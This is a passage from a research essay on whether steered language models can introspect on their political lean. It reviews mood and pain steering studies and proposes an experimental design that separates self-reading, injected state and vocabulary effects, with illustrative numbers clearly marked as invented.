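In a political experiment, a steered model could easily outperform the text-only control without having privileged access to its internal state. The control, an unsteered copy that finds a conservative paragraph in its own transcript, may still say that it has no political views. If the steered model says "I lean conservative", the vector may only have weakened its tendency to claim neutrality, since any reader could have inferred the lean from the paragraph. To support a claim of privileged access, the steered model must also outperform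 a reader who is asked about the author's politics.

### Ratings that move under steering

Numeric ratings seem at first to give a more encouraging result. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, asked eight open models to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were, from 0 to 9. The models had between 1 and 27 billion parameters. Each took part in 100 ten-turn conversations with a Gemini model playing the user, and the researchers asked for ratings after every turn. They left the questions and ratings out of the continuing conversation, so one rating couldn't affect the next. If p(i) is the model's probability of answering with the digit i, the rating is

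r = 0·p(0) + 1·p(1) + … + 9·p(9)

This average can change even when the most likely digit doesn't, so it is more sensitive than a single answer. The researchers also trained a probe for each mood and steered the models along the probe's direction. The rating moved as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and mood, and in the opposite direction in two. Switching from negative steering to equally strong positive steering raised the ratings by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the mood.

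A comparison with random directions weakens this evidence. Martorell and Bianchi steered each of the two smallest Llama models along 20 random directions of the same length as the probe's direction. The probe's direction had a larger effect than all 20 in only four of eight cases. In the smallest model, steering along "interest" changed the interest rating by 0.70 points, while one random direction changed it by 3.83.

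The ratings weren't specific to the mood they were meant to measure either. In unsteered conversations, a rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of 32 cases, and chance would give 8. Llama 3.1 8B's happiness rating, for example, had an association of 0.77 with the probe for interest and only 0.10 with the one for happiness. Similarity between the probes explained little of this pattern. A more direct test would be to steer a model along "happy" and ask how focused it is, but the researchers steered only along the mood they asked about.

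The ratings also changed little when the question was about the user. A model's rating of itself had an association of 0.27 to 0.38 with its rating of the user, depending on the mood. The association was only slightly stronger, at 0.31 to 0.44, with its rating of "the assistant", which is another name for itself. Some similarity is natural, since a cheerful user may bring out a cheerful reply. But for focus, the model's rating of itself matched its rating of the user more closely than its rating of the assistant.

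### The question changes the reading

Asking for a rating changed the activations that the probe measured. Martorell and Bianchi compared the probe's score at the start of the model's answer to the rating question with its score at the start of the next ordinary reply. They expressed the difference as

(average score after the question − average score at the next reply) / standard deviation at the next reply

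Asking the model about its feelings shifted the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. Asking about the length of its last reply shifted the score just as much, so the effect was not specific to feelings. Both questions asked for a single digit, and preparing to write one may account for much of the change. Even so, a probe score taken after the question is a poor measure of the model's state before it.

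Across all 32 cases, the probe explained 8.4% of the variation in ratings when the researchers read it after the question, but only 1.0% when they read it over the preceding reply. The stronger match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model is already computing its answer by then and the probe may be detecting the rating the model is about to give.

Martorell and Bianchi separated the two periods more directly in Llama 3.2 3B by limiting when the vector was active. The table shows how many points the rating changed between a negative and a positive push.

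| Mood | Whole conversation, question and answer | Conversation before the question | From the question onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

The model could have drawn on the earlier steered activations through its key-value cache, but it barely did so, except for focus. Most of the effect came from having the vector active while the model read the question and began its answer. Steering one earlier reply had almost no effect on any rating, although it moved the probe score over that reply by 9 to 16 standard deviations. The experiment covered only one small model, but its result agrees with Ferrara's main finding for pain. Leaving the vector on can produce ratings that appear to describe a state the model already had.

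Researchers sometimes use steered self-reports to confirm that steering has worked. For example, *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) had steered Qwen2.5 models choose between six emotions and "neutral" in shuffled order. The intended label came out ahead at no more than 29 of 88 layers for anger and happiness, and no more than 7 for fear, disgust or surprise. Even a better result would not have confirmed an emotional state, because the steering vector could have directly made the label more likely.

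### What a left–right rating would show

Suppose a researcher asks a model to place itself on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right). In this invented example, the model rates itself 4.0 when steered left and 6.0 when steered right. Its answers to two more questions under the same vector cast doubt on what would otherwise look like a clear success.

| Question | Pushed left | Pushed right | Change |
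|---|---|---|---|
| Where do you stand politically? | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Where does the author of this weather report stand? | 4.2 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| How formal are you? | 5.1 | 5.2 | 0.1 |

Steering hardly changes the formality rating, so the vector's effect is specifically political. But most of the shift in the model's left–right self-rating also appears when it rates a stranger's weather report. At most 0.3 of the 2.0 points is specific to its rating of itself, and even that could come from its own earlier answers. So a left–right self-rating that moves under steering is, on its own, weak evidence of introspection.

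Subtracting the stranger's rating can exaggerate the change specific to the model. If steering shifts the model's standard of comparison, as it seemed to do to Llama-2 in Zhang's study, the model might rate the weather reporter further left while rating itself further right. The researcher should therefore report the change in each rating as well as the difference. The user is also a poor choice of stranger, because the vector may represent the user's politics, as Tam suggests.

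### From feelings to opinions

The results for pain and mood may not carry over to politics. A model can answer "Do you favour lower taxes?" by considering taxes, as the transparency account describes, and steering may change its judgement of them. It has no obvious way to answer "Are you in pain?" like this, because no fact about the outside world settles the answer. Political self-descriptions might therefore shift in the steered direction even in models that never report injected pain. That would be evidence that the model was expressing a view, but not that it had monitored an internal state.

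Training may also discourage claims of suffering more strongly than statements of political opinion, or less strongly. Tagliabue and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove a denial of feelings, which does not show how a model would behave without its political script. A political lean is also largely a matter of how a model would answer political questions, so Ferrara's neutral tasks might reveal little of it, even with a strong vector.

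Model size is another limit. Ferrara tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, and Martorell and Bianchi tested models of up to 27 billion, all in a compressed form that may have affected the ratings. Within that range, larger models were better at distinguishing themselves from the user, but their ratings were no more specific to the right mood. Lindsey's best results came from Claude models that outside researchers cannot steer or probe in this way.

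None of Ferrara's questions explained how a model could draw on its earlier computations. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues greatly raised detection in a Qwen model of the same size by including such an explanation, so it might have produced more reports in Ferrara's tests too. It might also have produced more false reports, as it did in Llama 3.3 70B. A political study that included the explanation would therefore need to repeat the sham, reader and external conditions with the same prompt.

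## An experiment that could tell the views apart

*Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* is the political study closest to this question. It steered open models with emotion vectors and measured the effect on their politics. The study covered 84 steered conditions and found directional bias in answers to concrete policy questions, not in partisan identity. It also made a vector from two moral theories, one that judges acts by rules and one that judges them by results. In Mistral-7B, this vector shifted answers on moral dilemmas as predicted but moved neither of the study's political measures. In Gemma-2-9B, it didn't shift the moral answers either.

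This suggests that steering can change what a model says about policy without changing its party label, so a researcher has to measure both. But none of those vectors was meant to represent a political position, so the experiment still needs to be done. The design below measures policy answers and party label. Most of its parts come from published studies, but the combination is new and nobody has run it. The results that illustrate it are invented.

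### One trial

The researcher starts with left and right vectors that have passed the earlier checks on held-out issues. A user asks how to remove limescale from a kettle, and the model answers with no vector active. The researcher saves the answer and runs the exchange through the model again, adding the right vector at every token. The researcher then switches the vector off and asks where the model stands politically. Other trials use the left vector, a random vector or no vector.

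The experiment uses a saved answer about kettles because the vector would change the text if the model wrote a new one with it on. In Ferrara's study of pain, steering changed 79 to 100% of the answers to neutral tasks, depending on the model, vector and dose. When Tam steered Llama, even its advice on where to live took on a political slant. The saved answer has the same words in every trial, so they reveal nothing about the vector, and the model is still reading its own writing.

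The researcher also has to check that the vector still affects policy answers after it is switched off. Most political steering studies leave the vector on while the model answers. Martorell and Bianchi found, in one small model, that steering only the earlier part of a conversation barely changed most of the model's later ratings, and the effect of political steering might fade in the same way. The model would then no longer lean right when asked about its politics, and "I have no political views" would be a more accurate answer than "I lean conservative".

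To check, the researcher copies the stored conversation, asks policy questions in one copy and asks about the model's own politics in another. The shift in the policy answers, E, is the lean that an accurate self-description should match. If E is close to zero at every usable dose, the researcher will have to leave the vector on during questioning. The vector can then affect the self-description directly, so the comparison with another author's text, described below, is essential.

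*Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) offers a useful precedent for wording the question. It asked 791 personas, all played by language models, to place themselves on a scale from 1, the furthest left in Spanish politics, to 10, the furthest right, using an item adapted from a Spanish opinion poll. In one set of personas, 41% answered exactly 5, compared with 17% in the other set and 22% of poll respondents. The middle of the scale is 5.5, so a model that picks 5 to mean "in the centre" scores slightly left of centre.

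Seven positions from "far left" to "far right", scored from −3 to 3, avoid this problem because they have a true centre. As in the Spanish item, the question should name the country whose politics it refers to. Each position gets a letter, and an eighth letter stands for "I have no political position". The researcher reads the probability of each letter as the first token of the reply. If p(i) is the probability of the letter for position i, the model's self-placement is

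R = Σ i·p(i) / Σ p(i), with i running from −3 to 3

This leaves out the eighth letter, whose probability the researcher reports separately as the denial rate.

The experiment also needs to control for the order of the options. When Graham and colleagues asked their original model to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option, it picked the left-leaning one 78% of the time when that option came first and 61% when it came second. Order had a larger effect on the version they had trained on right-leaning economics, which picked the left-leaning option 62% of the time when it came first and 23% when it came second. With the right-leaning option always first, the training seemed to cut left-leaning choices by 38 percentage points, but the drop averaged over both orders was 27 points. The political experiment has eight options, so eight rotated orders are enough to put each option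 under every letter once.

### Setting the text against the state

In the kettle trials the model has no political text to read, so a shift in R can't come from self-reading. To find out how much the model relies on its own text when it has some, the researcher starts the conversation with an exchange about taxing the rich. The model's answer leans left in half the trials and right in the other half. The model wrote both answers earlier, under steering, and an unsteered reader has confirmed which way each one leans. The kettle exchange comes next, and the left or right vector is active only during that exchange.

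The order matters because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Adding the vector during the kettle exchange can't change how the model processed the earlier tax answer, but it may change how the model uses that answer when it processes the question.

Let S be −1 for the left vector and 1 for the right one, and let T be −1 or 1 for the lean of the tax answer. The researcher fits

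R = b0 + bS·S + bT·T + bST·S·T

Here b0 is the model's average self-placement, bS is the effect of the injected state, and bT is the effect of the visible text. The last coefficient, bST, measures how far the effect of the text depends on the state. Write RL for the average self-placement with a right state and left text, and name the other three combinations in the same way. Then

bS = (RR + RL − LR − LL) / 4

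bT = (RR + LR − RL − LL) / 4

bST = (RR + LL − RL − LR) / 4

Because S goes from −1 to 1, swapping the left vector for the right one moves the self-placement by twice bS on average. The invented averages below illustrate the four views, and the last row shows a second version of the script view.

| View | LL | LR | RL | RR | bS | bT | bST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has access to its state | −1.7 | −1.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
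| The model reads its own answers | −1.7 | 0.7 | −1.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| The vector supplies the words | −1.7 | −1.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A learned script holds | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The right vector weakens the script | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In ordinary political steering, the text and the state always agree, so the researcher sees only LL and RR. A model with access to its state and one that reads its own answers both go from −1.7 to 0.7 across those two columns, so only trials in which text and state disagree can distinguish them.

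The last row is easy to misread as the model noticing the steering. The right vector has weakened the model's habit of claiming neutrality, and the model now bases its self-placement on its tax answer. If that answer leans right, replacing the left vector with the right one raises the self-placement from −0.5 to 0.5. If the answer leans left, the same change moves the self-placement further left. A large bST is a sign that the self-placement is following the tax answer in this way.

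Repeating a trial adds no information, because the probabilities of the first token are the same each time. The researcher has to vary the neutral exchange, the tax answer, the wording of the question and the examples behind the vector. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* used a workable standard for judging the results, counting an effect only if it lay more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of eight random directions. With so few random directions, the standard deviation is uncertain, so an effect due to chance alone would pass about one time in a hundred. For the political experiment, the researcher would arbitrarily label one side of each random vector "right" and calculate its bS in the same way.

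### Subtracting the effect on every judgement

The first and third rows of the table are identical on purpose. Crossing text with state can't separate a model that has access to its lean from one whose vector makes "right" a likelier answer to any political question. To separate them, the researcher makes another copy of the conversation, shows the model a weather report by someone else, and asks where its author stands, with the same eight options. Fitting the same equation to these judgements gives a second state effect. The part specific to the model's description of itself is

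D = bS(self) − bS(other)

Suppose the effect on judgements about the weather reporter is 0.1 for the model with access and 0.9 for the model whose vector supplies the words. D is then 0.9 for the first model and 0.1 for the second, although both gave the same answers about themselves.

In Ferrara's test of Llama at the highest dose, the model's apparent success at naming pain disappeared after this subtraction. However, the 95% interval for the difference between the model's reports about itself and its judgements of a stranger's passage ran from about −11 to 10 percentage points, so the test could have missed a self-specific effect of several points. D combines the errors of two estimates, so the political experiment would need more trials to measure D than to measure bS alone. It would also need a dose at which the model still answers the question normally.

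Shifted standards of comparison can make D too large, but D can also be too small. People often assume that strangers share their opinions, and a model might do something similar. A real lean to the right would then also raise the model's rating of the weather reporter, and the subtraction would remove part of a sincere self-description. The researcher should therefore publish both state effects as well as the difference.

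A positive D could also come from the sentences used to build the vector. Ferrara built one pain direction from first-person sentences and another from matched third-person ones. The two directions were similar, with cosines of 0.63 to 0.73, but first-person sentences about pain moved the activations about twice as far along the original direction as third-person ones did. A political vector built from sentences such as "I want lower taxes" might likewise partly represent the speaker as well as the opinion, in which case the link between the lean and the self would come from the researcher's examples. Statements without a speaker, such as "Lower taxes would help the economy", largely avoid this problem. If D is still positive with a vector built from them, the link more probably came from the model.

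The researcher can make the same comparison with the text by presenting the tax answer as a stranger's and asking the model about the stranger's politics. If the model's placement of the stranger follows the text closely but its placement of itself doesn't, the model can recognize the slant but isn't applying it to itself. That result fits the view that its self-description is a learned script better than the view that it can't read its own answers.

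### Right on taxes and left on abortion

A vector that pushes a model to the right on everything can succeed through a single word. A model pushed right on taxes and left on abortion is harder to describe with one label. The researcher makes a separate vector for each issue, injects both over the kettle exchange, and asks the model for its own position on each issue in separate copies of the conversation. Across trials, the two vectors take all four combinations of left and right. The researcher fits

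R(taxes) = c0 + c1·S(taxes) + c2·S(abortion)

R(abortion) = d0 + d1·S(taxes) + d2·S(abortion)

If the self-description follows each issue, c1 and d2 are large, while c2 and d1 are close to zero. If the vectors only add up to a general sense of "right", all four effects are about the same size. The two pushes in a mixed trial then cancel, and the model puts itself near its usual position on both issues. For example, with invented numbers, a model that follows each issue might place itself at 1.0 on taxes and −1.0 on abortion, while a model with only a general label might place itself at 0.1 on both. Adding issues makes a lucky match less likely, since six issues have 64 possible patterns of left and right and a random guess would match the injected one about once in 64 trials.

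This only works if the vectors are separate. Hu and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.85 between two of their vectors at layer 8, so removing the shared part from one of them would leave √(1 − 0.85²), or about 53%, of its length. At layer 28, this would leave about 99%. Injecting at a later layer therefore gives better-separated vectors but leaves the model fewer layers in which to turn the state into a self-description.

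Even a clear pattern across issues would not rule out an effect on vocabulary, since a tax vector may favour particular answers to any question about taxes. The researcher should therefore also ask about a stranger's position on each issue. Asking for an overall label in the mixed trials would also be useful. No answer is obviously correct, but the replies would indicate which issues count most towards what the model calls "left" or "right".

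Kocielnik and colleagues created a harsher mismatch in their work on risk. They combined a vector B, which changed a model's choices, with a vector Q, which changed its questionnaire answers:

v = (1 − β)·B + s·β·Q, rescaled to length one

Choices and self-description moved together in 91% of cases when s was 1, but usually diverged when s was −1. Raising β from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the mismatch rate from 66% to 87% but weakened the effect on choices.

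In a political version, the model would argue for lower taxes and call itself left-wing. This self-description would be false, but it would still follow the injected vector and could produce a large D. So a large D in the main experiment doesn't prove that the self-description depends on the model's stance. As a further precaution, the researcher can remove the self-description direction from the policy vector and check that R still moves with E.

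### Reading the possible results

A model might detect political steering without detecting its direction, and the coefficient bS would not measure this. The researcher therefore also asks, in another copy, whether anything has shifted the model's political views, and compares the probability of "yes" under the left, right and random vectors with the probability in the sham trials.

The control questions should include some that the model is uncertain about. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that injecting a concept hardly changed a model's answers to easy factual questions, but changed its answers to commonly misunderstood ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Under several prompts, those answers moved more than the answer about the injection. The model is probably also easily swayed on questions about political views.

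| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Self-placement follows the text: bT is large, bS near zero | Self-reading | Whether the model would use its state if it had no political text, which the kettle-only trials test |
| Self-placement follows the state: bS is large, bT near zero | Information from the activations reaches the answer | Whether the route is access, a fresh judgement of the issues or favoured words; a small D points to favoured words |
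| Self-placement follows both | The model combines two sources, or uses different ones under different wordings | Whether the state effect survives the subtraction |
| "Yes" rises under both vectors, but bS is near zero | The model is sensitive to a disturbance | Whether it registers the change as political; a random vector may do the same |
| Nothing moves, although E does | A script, or information that never reaches the answer | Effects too small to see, and other layers, doses and wordings |

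The fourth result would match what Lederman and Mahowald found with injected words. If the model gave a default answer such as "left" under both vectors, its self-placement would move the same way under each and bS would stay near zero. The researcher should therefore compare each vector with the sham trials separately.

If self-placement follows the state but E is zero, favoured words are the likelier explanation, however neatly the numbers follow the vector.

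To conclude that nothing moved, the researcher needs more than a statistically insignificant result. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* gives an example. It asked eight open models whether their computation had been altered, and scored how well their answers separated altered from unaltered runs. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the main set of 11,216 paired trials gave 0.5007, and the study ruled out an advantage as small as 0.15 percentage points. A model trained to report interventions got all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs right on the same test, so the test could detect success.

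The political researcher could decide in advance that a bS below 0.2 is too small to matter. If self-placements vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of one point, about 210 independent trials would give an 80% chance of ruling out an effect that large, provided the true effect is zero. Trials that share a vector or a tax answer aren't fully independent, so the experiment would need more than 210.

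A probe at the question can confirm that some trace of the vector remains, but this is weak evidence that the model had a political lean to describe, since Rubin and colleagues could still detect such traces in untrained networks 256 tokens after the altered text. The change in policy answers, E, is better evidence.

### Blocking the route to the answer

These comparisons don't identify which parts of the network produce the self-description. If the model forms a political lean and then reports it using separate parts of the network, blocking those parts should remove the report but not the lean.

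The gate heads in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* are an obvious place to start. In steered trials, both for questions about the model's politics and for questions about policy, the researcher blocks these heads by replacing their output at the last token of the question with their output from the matching sham trial. Suppose this cuts bS from 1.0 to 0.2 but cuts the shift in policy answers only from 1.2 to 1.1. Blocking the heads would then have removed 80% of the effect on the self-description and about 8% of the effect on the stance. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers should reduce neither effect.

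This outcome would count against the idea that the model describes its position simply by considering the issue afresh. If it did, the policy answer and the self-description would come from the same judgement, so a block that weakened one should weaken the other. But a preference for certain words could still explain the result. The blocked heads might carry a preference for "right" from the kettle exchange to any question about political labels. Applying the same block while the model judges the weather reporter would test this. If that judgement loses its state effect too, the heads help with political labelling in general.

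The researcher can also do the reverse, putting the heads' outputs from a right-steered trial into a sham trial. If the model now places itself on the right but its policy answers don't change, those outputs are enough to produce a false self-description. Zou and colleagues made a similar substitution in runs without an injected word, and their models then reported injections more often.

The experiment faces a practical obstacle in Llama 3.1 8B, which several political studies used. Zou and colleagues looked for gate heads in layers 13 to 16 and found the router head in layer 17, but Tam injected the partisan vector at layer 18. A change at one layer can affect only later layers, at the same token and at the tokens that follow, so Tam's vector could not affect those heads until the model had produced the first token of its answer. The researcher would have to inject the vector earlier or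 look for reporting heads in later layers. The drawback of injecting earlier is that Tam's probes separated the parties less well there, with an AUC of 0.67 to 0.89 in layers 5 to 13.

A block can also seem to work because it has damaged the model's ability to answer. Kocielnik and colleagues removed the twelve directions they had linked to shortcuts from the activations of their steered models as the models answered questionnaires. Steering then had no effect on the answers, whereas removing twelve random directions left 99% of the effect. But removing the shortcut directions also changed the answers of unsteered models, so it may have damaged their ability to give a rating at all. In the political test, the blocked model should still be able to rate how formal a letter is, and the block should not change where the model places itself politically when it is unsteered.

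Any circuit found this way might matter only for injected states. In the models that Tang and colleagues trained, natural and altered values reached the report through overlapping but distinct sets of attention heads. A block that stops a model from describing an injected lean might not affect its description of a lean acquired in training. The models that Graham and colleagues fine-tuned on economics answers would be good for testing this.

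### Doses, refusals and stronger claims

Because the text is fixed, its words can't reveal the vector, but they aren't necessarily politically neutral. Tam's probe scored tidy, structured answers as slightly Republican, so instructions for descaling a kettle, which often come in numbered steps, might score that way too. A constant slant would affect b0 rather than bS, but it could still change how the model responds to a vector, which is another reason to use many passages in different styles. The model also didn't write the saved answer while steered, so the experiment can't test whether writing the answer helps a model recognize its lean.

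The size of the push is a more serious difficulty. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam measured the aligned Llama model's partisan score on 84 prompts, and the scores ran from −0.011 to 0.388. The strongest push along the full partisan direction moved the score by about 30 times the width of that range. A model might notice such a push and still be unable to notice a lean of ordinary size. Yet smaller pushes may leave the aligned model's text neutral, as Tam's single-feature pushes did. The researcher should start near the natural range and report the smallest push that moves E and the smallest that moves R. If E moves only under pushes that take the score far outside that range, the experiment is about an artificial state.

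If the model chooses "I have no political position" with a probability of 99%, R is calculated from the remaining 1%, and a small disturbance could change it a lot. Dropping that option would fix this, but Tam argues that forced-choice questionnaires make a model pick a side when it would otherwise present both, so the lean they find may come from the format. The researcher should run the question with and without the option. If the state effect appears only when the model can't decline, it's evidence about how the model chooses between labels under pressure, and weaker evidence about how it would describe itself to a user.

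Singh and colleagues would still object that a model's answers alone can't establish introspection in their strong sense, in which one process monitors another. They suggest that such monitoring should rely on separable circuits and fail in its own way, for instance by attaching the wrong confidence to a correct answer. The researcher could look for this kind of failure by asking how confident the model is in its self-placement and searching for a block that changes the confidence without changing the placement or the policy answers.

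The blocking test is relevant to the first mark, and it goes beyond behavioural evidence because it intervenes inside the network. But a set of heads that only passed a political label from the stored conversation to the answer would also pass the test, because they would be separable from the heads behind the policy answers and the self-description would depend on them. Singh and colleagues could still say that nothing in this relay represented the lean as a state of the model itself.
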